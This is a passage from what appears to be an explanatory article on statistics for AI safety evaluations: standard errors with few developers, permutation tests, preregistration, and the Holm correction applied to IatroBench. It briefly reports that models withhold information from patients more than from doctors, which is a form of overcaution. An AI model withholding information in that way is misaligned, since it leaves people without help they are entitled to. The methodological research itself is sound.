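Causes specific to one developer affect all its responses together, so averaging over more items doesn't remove their effect. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* makes the same point about US states, where surveying more residents doesn't remove the effect of a local shock. If such causes move each developer's change in score by a standard deviation of 2 points, they add a standard error of 2.8 points to the comparison of A with B.

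| Independent items per score | Standard error from items alone | Standard error including developers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 2,000 | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 50,000 | 0.4 points | 2.9 points |

With only A and B, an analyst can't estimate this variation. One alternative is to treat any shock as a departure from parallel trends and put a bound on it.

With more comparison developers, we can estimate the uncertainty. Suppose nine developers didn't adopt the training, and their scores rose by 5.2, 7.1, 7.6, 9.3, 10.0, 10.6, 12.4, 13.0 and 14.8 points. The average rise is 10 points, so the estimated effect for A is still 8. The spread of these changes already includes run variation and much of the item error.

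#### Why ordinary standard errors fail

The usual regression gives A its own coefficient, so it fits A's change exactly and leaves a residual of zero. A standard error that allows the two groups to have different variances therefore includes no noise from A's change, only the error in the average of the other nine. Their changes have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, which gives a standard error of 3.1/√9, or about 1 point. If A's change varies as much as theirs, the correct figure is 3.1 × √(1 + 1/9), or about 3.3 points.

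Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated this problem with 100 untreated units and a treatment that had no effect. A test that should have reported an effect 5% of the time did so 84% of the time with one treated unit and 15% with five. They advise against reporting such standard errors for difference in differences with one treated group. Adding more generations to the regression can introduce another error (Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan, 2004). A developer's successive scores are usually correlated, so a formula that treats them as independent makes the estimate look too precise.

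Conley and Taber's solution, as Alvarez and colleagues describe it, uses the untreated developers to estimate how much A's change might vary. Suppose A's change without treatment would have come from the same distribution as the other nine developers' changes. It would then be equally likely to hold any rank among the ten, so there is an 80% chance that it would lie between the smallest and largest of the other nine, 5.2 and 14.8 points. Subtracting these from A's actual change of 18 points gives an 80% interval for the effect of 3.2 to 12.8 points. Donald and Lang's method requires the stronger assumption that the changes are normally distributed with equal variance, and gives a 95% interval of 0.5 to 15.5 points.

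Both methods fail if A is unlike the others. In the capability example, A would have gained 16 points without the training because its capability grew faster, so the true effect of 2 points lies outside the first interval. A's change might also be more variable than the others'. *Inference with a single treated cluster* (2020) offers a test that allows for this, but Alvarez and colleagues explain that the analyst must set an upper limit on how much more variable the treated group can be.

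#### A permutation test

A permutation test compares A's result with the results for developers that didn't adopt the training. It takes three steps:

1. Subtract the average change of the other nine developers from A's change, which gives 8 points.
2. Pretend that each of the other developers was the treated one, and repeat the calculation.
3. Find the share of the ten results that are at least as large as A's.

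The next largest result is 4.4 points, for the developer whose score rose by 14.8. Only A's result reaches 8, so the one-sided p-value is 1/10, or 0.10. That is the smallest p-value possible with ten developers. Even if A's score had risen by 40 points, A would still rank first out of ten. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 comparison developers, and there may not be that many with comparable models.

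A second treated developer would help much more than extra items. There are 45 ways to choose two developers out of ten, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/45, or about 0.02.

The test is exact if chance decided which developer adopted the training. It can also work if the score changes developers would have had without the training are interchangeable. If A adopted the training because its capability was about to jump, neither condition holds, and a small p-value could reflect the jump rather than the training.

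A's earlier generations could also serve as comparisons, but there are only two. A's gain minus B's was −1 and 3 points in those generations and 8 points in the latest. The latest difference is the largest of the three, so the p-value is 1/3, the smallest possible with three generations.

### A preregistered test with five models

*IatroBench* tries to relate safety training directly to behaviour across developers. Before collecting the main data, Gringras used public information to rank six models by how much safety training they appeared to have had. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between what they withheld from patients and from doctors. This gap measures selective withholding, so a larger one is not a better safety score.

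The registered plan excluded GPT-5.2 because the model often returned nothing to the doctors. That left five models, ranked here from least to most safety training.

| Model | Training rank | Gap | Rank of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 0.38 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 0.37 | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 0.31 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 0.65 | 5 |

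The squared differences between the ranks add up to 18, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 18)/(5 × 24) = 0.10. The one-sided p-value is 0.475.

The test could have detected only an almost perfect relation, so this result is not evidence that safety training has no effect on the gap. Gringras puts the threshold for significance above 0.90. By an exact count, a correlation of 0.90 would just pass, since 5 of the 120 possible orders of five models give a correlation that high, but 0.80 would fail.

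Gringras also tested for the absence of a meaningful relation, defined as a correlation between −0.30 and 0.30. The 90% interval ran from −0.79 to 0.85, so the data couldn't establish that either. The benchmark's 3,600 responses did little to narrow the interval because the ranking contained only five models.

Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret. The models differ in many ways besides safety training, and Opus graded all the responses used to calculate these gaps, including its own. With another judge, the gap was only 0.06 for Opus and 0.83 for Llama 4.

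### Choosing the analysis in advance

An analyst who tests enough benchmarks will eventually find an effect, even if safety training has none. In that case, testing ten independent benchmarks at the 5% level gives a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one false positive. The chance is lower if the benchmarks share items or skills, but the problem remains.

The Holm correction allows for the number of tests. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. For the gaps of the five models in *IatroBench*, it works as follows:

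| Model | p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0.002 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Opus | 0.003 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.014 | 0.017 | Yes |
| Gemini | 0.032 | 0.025 | No |
| Mistral | 0.150 | 0.050 | No |

Gemini's result would have counted as significant on its own.

The correction works only if the analyst counts every test, including the abandoned ones. It also doesn't account for the many choices that never appear as separate tests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that two widely cited methods for preserving safety during further training, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, were tested with different harmful questions and different judges. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras listed 29 choices that a researcher could have made differently. A specification curve repeats the analysis under many combinations of such choices and shows all the results. Gringras planned a main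 curve with 18 combinations and an exploratory one with 384.

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. Gringras calls it virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. It makes changes of plan visible, though it doesn't prevent mistakes. In the scaffolding study, the items registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to measure factual recall, so Gringras added a real sycophancy test in an addendum and kept the original items as a control.

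Departing from a registered analysis plan can also change a conclusion. In the main analysis of *IatroBench*, all six models omitted significantly more than a set threshold. In the registered analysis, which averaged by scenario and excluded empty responses, every model except GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08) did. Readers can see the difference because the plan was public and Gringras reported both results.

A useful plan for A would specify one main benchmark, the judge and its prompt, the comparison developers, the capability adjustment and the scale. It would also set the size below which an effect counts as negligible, so that readers could tell a precise null result from a noisy one. Registering the plan now would add little for the published figures of 60% and 78%, because the analyst has already seen them. It would be far more convincing for A's next generation, provided the analyst registers it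 before anyone tests the model.
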